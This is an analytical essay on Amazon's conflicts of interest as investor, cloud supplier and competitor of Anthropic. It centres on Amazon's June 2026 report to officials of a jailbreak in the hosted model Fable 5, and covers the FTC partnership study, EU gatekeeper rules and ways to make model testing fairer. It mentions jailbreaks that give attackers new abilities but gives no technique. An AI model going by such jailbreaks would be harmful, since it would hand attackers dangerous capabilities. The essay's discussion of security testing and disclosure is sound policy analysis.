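A better rule for hosted models would cover how they are used. It could require platforms to report confirmed serious misuse, or a jailbreak that gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, to one named office and the developer at the same time. Platforms should still be free to phone officials in an emergency, but should have to send a written report within a few days. Under such a rule, Amazon could still have made its call on June 11, but Anthropic would have received the same information that day.

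## When the platform is also an investor, supplier and competitor

When Amazon called officials about Fable 5 in June 2026, it owned part of Anthropic, sold its models, rented computers to it and competed with it. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft in its share prospectus as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times. It warns investors that the three companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. In the confidential draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic also wrote that depending on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and affect its access to computing.

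A company has a conflict of interest when others rely on its honest judgement and it stands to gain or lose from what it tells them. Amazon had several such interests in June, and some gave it a reason to want Fable 5 kept online.

### What Amazon owns and what Anthropic owes

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and announced another $4 billion in November 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon added $5 billion in April 2026 and said it might invest $20 billion more. That deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although other investors had made offers valuing it at more than $800 billion.

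Press reports on Amazon's investment in Anthropic probably differ only on how much Amazon had already paid, since the paid and future amounts in each report add up to $33 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, gives $8 billion invested and up to $25 billion still to come, Daily Sabah gives at least $13 billion and up to $20 billion, and Hindustan Times gives $18 billion and up to $15 billion.

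The published percentages are harder to compare. Much of Amazon's money went into convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares, and only some of the figures include them. A "fully diluted" figure also counts shares not yet issued that employees and others have a right to receive. The June estimate in the table comes from Fortune (2026), the October figures from Bloomberg's calculations in Hindustan Times, and the November figures from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

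| Date | Amazon's stake | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mid-to-high teens | Outside estimates from Amazon's public filings |
| October 2026 | About 9% | Fully diluted shares, without Amazon's outstanding notes |
| October 2026 | About 20% | The same, plus notes worth about 11% |
| After the November listing | 14.7% | All the stock Anthropic has issued |
| After the November listing | 23.8% | The same, if Amazon converted every note |

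Amazon has also accepted a 12% limit on its ownership. It can waive this limit but has chosen not to. The 14.7% figure does not necessarily break the limit. By Bloomberg's numbers, there would be about 16.7 billion fully diluted shares, and Amazon's 1.92 billion would be about 11.5% of those.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so it cannot use them to control the company. On November 19, the shares were worth about $159 billion at the offer price and about $214 billion at that day's trading price of $111.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Asianet Newsable also reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC that month that Amazon planned to keep its shares for a long time and had not invested to "make a quick buck".

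Anthropic also pays the cloud companies that invest in it. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033, Amazon $110 billion by the end of 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the machines it rents. That averages roughly $16 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon, even though Anthropic calls AWS its primary cloud provider.

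Amazon also competes with Anthropic. It trains its own Nova models and has invested in OpenAI, whose models it sells alongside Claude on Bedrock. If customers moved from Claude to GPT, Amazon could lose money on its Anthropic investment and recover some of it through its OpenAI investment.

### What Amazon stood to gain or lose in June

Amazon's largest known interest was its shareholding in Anthropic. In early June, Fortune estimated that the stake was worth at least roughly $135 billion. At $135 billion, each 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $1.35 billion on paper. Amazon had just booked a $16.8 billion pre-tax gain on Anthropic for the first quarter of 2026. Roytburg writes that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit that quarter.

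Amazon's fees for selling Claude were tiny by comparison. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion. If about 48% of this came through the clouds, as in the half-year as a whole, they sold about $61 million of its services a day. If all those sales had stopped for the 18 days that the export controls lasted, the three platforms together would have lost about $180 million in fees at the average rate for 2025, or about $400 million at the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's 2026 accounts. Amazon's actual loss must have been much smaller, because only two Claude models went offline and the other platforms made some of the sales.

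| Amazon's role | Likely effect of a shutdown on Amazon | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder in Anthropic | Loss | About $1.35 billion for each 1% fall in Anthropic's value |
| Seller of Claude | Loss | Under $400 million, probably far less |
| Supplier of computing to Anthropic | Little change at first | Anthropic had already committed more than $100 billion |
| Developer of Nova and investor in OpenAI | Possible gain | Unknown |
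| Supplier to the US government | Possible goodwill for the warning | Unknown |
| Possible target of hackers | Gain, if the flaw was dangerous | Unknown |

The gains are hard to estimate. Bedrock customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Nova or GPT, but also to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which kept working. Goodwill in Washington may have been worth more, since Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon and other agencies, and the administration was already at odds with Anthropic. But Amazon could also lose goodwill among AI developers by giving a warning, because they have to trust it with their newest models.

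Two analysts told Roytburg that they suspected commercial motives. David Linthicum said Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe argued that Amazon is losing the race to build frontier models, so a setback for the leader doesn't hurt it much. That makes sense for Amazon's own Nova models, but Amazon also owns shares in Anthropic, and a setback for Anthropic could reduce the value of those shares by more than Nova was likely to gain in a few weeks.

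Amazon is unlikely to have been trying to buy its remaining Anthropic shares more cheaply. A 15% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $20 billion on its existing stake. Amazon had about $20 billion left to invest, so even if the price of the new shares also fell by 15%, it would have saved only about $3 billion.

None of this establishes whether Amazon acted in good faith, because a warning can be sincere or misleading whether the company profits or loses money from it. Jassy may have weighed the share price, the danger to banks, both or neither. The researchers who found the jailbreak may never have thought about Amazon's investments. Amazon warned officials, who chose the remedy. No public evidence shows that Amazon asked for a shutdown or expected one, so the gains and losses from a shutdown are a poor guide to its executives' motives.

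It would help to know whether Amazon ran the same test on Nova and on OpenAI's models, and whether it told Anthropic first. Roytburg notes that, according to some reports, Amazon did go to Anthropic before the White House. If they are right, Amazon is less likely to have been plotting against a rival, because Anthropic could have fixed the problem before officials heard of it.

In September 2026, Amazon spokesperson Tom Parnell told Bloomberg that companies should release powerful models only after evaluating them thoroughly and making sure they are safe, according to Asianet Newsable. He wanted technology companies and governments to work together on safeguards, and rejected the idea that safety and innovation conflict. This general position is consistent with the June warning, but Parnell stated it three months later, when Amazon had a strong incentive to sound consistent. It fits less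 well with AWS's decision to keep Fable 5 on sale, unless Amazon thought the flaw was tolerable or had no choice under its contract.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, examined these partnerships before Fable 5 existed. In January 2024 it ordered Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of an offence. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

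The staff found that cloud companies learned things about their partners that an ordinary host would not. At least one had access to customer numbers for its partner developer's own service and viewed the service's revenue trends week by week. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One cloud company wrote that its partnership gave it a "crystal ball" into AI developers' future computing needs.

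Some of the information could help a cloud company build competing models. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. At least one planned to train its models on the outputs of its partner's models, and some partners placed engineers in each other's teams. In another internal document, a company in the study noted the risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research.

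A platform that runs a managed model service can learn some of this without owning shares, because it can see which models customers choose and how heavily they use them. At least one cloud company compared the use of its own models with that of other developers' models and based business decisions on the comparison. A small developer that sells through Bedrock or Azure may therefore show a much larger competitor which of its products is most successful.

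Security testing raises the same problem, though the FTC staff did not study it. When Amazon's researchers get past Claude's safeguards, they learn where a competitor's product is weak. Amazon could use this knowledge to protect customers, strengthen Nova or persuade a bank to choose another model.

The FTC staff removed many names and details from the study to protect business secrets, so readers usually cannot tell whether a finding concerns Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and said that measuring the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in the agency's press release, saying such partnerships could "create lock-in" and reveal information in ways that undermine competition. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak filed a separate statement that agreed with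 the report in part and dissented in part (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025).

The sums have also grown. The FTC staff counted $10.55 billion of investment in Anthropic by Amazon and Google, and by October 2026 the two had invested about $41 billion. Anthropic's 2023 contract committed it to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years, a small fraction of the current minimum. OpenAI, by contrast, has become less tied to one cloud provider. Microsoft was its exclusive provider at the time of the FTC staff report, but customers can now also buy OpenAI's models from Amazon.

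### Whether AWS and Azure are gatekeepers under EU law

The European Union's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission impose special duties on very large platforms before anyone proves that they have harmed competition. A company becomes a gatekeeper for a particular service if it meets three conditions:

- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- The service is an important gateway through which businesses reach their customers.
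- The company has an entrenched and durable position, or will foreseeably have one soon.

The act presumes that a company meets these conditions if it is big enough and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. AWS and Azure fall below the thresholds. A user count suits a social network or an app store much better than a cloud service, where one customer may be an airline or bank serving millions of people. The act therefore also lets the Commission designate a service below the thresholds after investigating how important it is.

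The Commission opened investigations of AWS and Azure on November 18, 2025. On June 25, 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, it told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that both services should be designated. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*, the Commission found that they are the EU's two largest cloud services, that their capacity and investment have far outpaced competitors', and that customers find it difficult or expensive to leave. It also called AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud. Pala (2026), in *EU moves to bring Amazon, Microsoft cloud services under tougher competition rules*, adds that the two companies appear to keep much of the growing demand for AI within their own ecosystems.

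Amazon replied that the Commission "fails to account for the range of cloud solutions" available to Europeans, The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* reports. Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google Cloud and Gemini. Microsoft obviously wants its competitor to face the same rules, but its objection has some merit for AI. Google also owns a large part of Anthropic, sells Claude and competes with it, and Anthropic has promised to spend more with Google than with either of the others. Designating only AWS and Azure would leave Google Cloud, which has the same mix of roles, outside the rules.

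The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision by late November 2026, so the word "names" in The News International's headline is premature. If the Commission designates the services, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* puts the maximum fine at 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

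Designation could help with one of the problems the FTC staff described. Article 6(2) of the act forbids a gatekeeper from using non-public data from its business users to compete with them. This would probably stop Amazon from using Anthropic's sales figures on Bedrock to plan Nova, at least for business in the EU. But the act is about competition, so it would not set rules for when Amazon must report a security flaw, whom it must contact or what it must disclose about its own interests.

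### Ways to manage the conflict

A platform could separate the staff who test hosted models from those who sell them, build competing models or manage investments. The testers would keep their findings from the other teams and report to a security executive whose pay did not depend on cloud sales. Banks use similar barriers to keep their traders from learning confidential information held by their advisers.

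The FTC study gives some reason to doubt such barriers. At least one cloud company publicly claimed that separate teams handled its investment in a developer and the developer's promise to buy cloud services, but internal documents suggested that more than one company saw the two as linked. Barriers also stop working at the level of chief executive. Jassy is responsible for Amazon's security, sales and investments, and he reportedly made the calls in June. With a barrier in place, the security executive would have made them instead.

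Declaring interests to officials would be much easier. Before describing the jailbreak, Amazon could have told the Treasury secretary that it owned a large stake in Anthropic, had invested in OpenAI and sold its own models. It could also have said whether it had tested its own models in the same way. This would have taken a minute, and a short email afterwards would have left a record. Officials surely knew that Amazon was an investor, but they may not have known how large its stake was, since Amazon did not publish the percentage.

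Officials can't tell from a declaration how far to discount a warning, though. They might dismiss a real danger because the caller sells a competing product, or trust a weak finding because the caller seems to be acting against its own investment.

Officials would have better evidence if platforms tested every model equally. Suppose a platform sells five equally safe models, one of them its own, and each week spent testing a model has a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw. If its researchers spend ten weeks on each of the other four models and none on the platform's own, they should find about two flaws in each competitor's model and none in the platform's. Every report would be true, but an official reading them would wrongly conclude that the platform's own model was the safest.

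The platform should therefore run the same tests on its own models and report the results together. It can spend less effort on weaker models, because jailbreaking them matters less, but it should prioritize models by capability, not by owner. Anthropic says that several less capable models could reproduce what Amazon found. In June, Amazon could have checked this before its call or within a day of it. If the other models had been unable to reproduce the findings, Amazon's warning would have been much stronger.

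Independent evaluators could then repeat the test. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, complained to Roytburg that "there's nothing open and public about how we are determining this." An evaluator that published its method, even after a delay, would answer much of that complaint. Finding one without ties to either side is hard, because private evaluators often need the companies they judge to give them access to models and computing. The government's testing body belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5. It could test a platform's claim, but it is less well placed to judge the department's response.

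Equal testing and declarations seem the best place to start, since a platform could adopt both without a new law. Outside evaluation takes longer and makes most sense when officials are considering a restriction. In an emergency, officials could impose the restriction first, provided that an evaluator checked the finding behind it within a few days and the restriction lapsed if the finding failed that check.

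Making Amazon sell its Anthropic shares could make the conflict worse in a case like Fable 5, even though it looks like a more thorough solution. The shareholding was Amazon's strongest known financial reason to avoid a needless shutdown. Without it, Amazon would still have sold competing models and wanted government contracts, but it would have had much less to lose from a false alarm about Claude.
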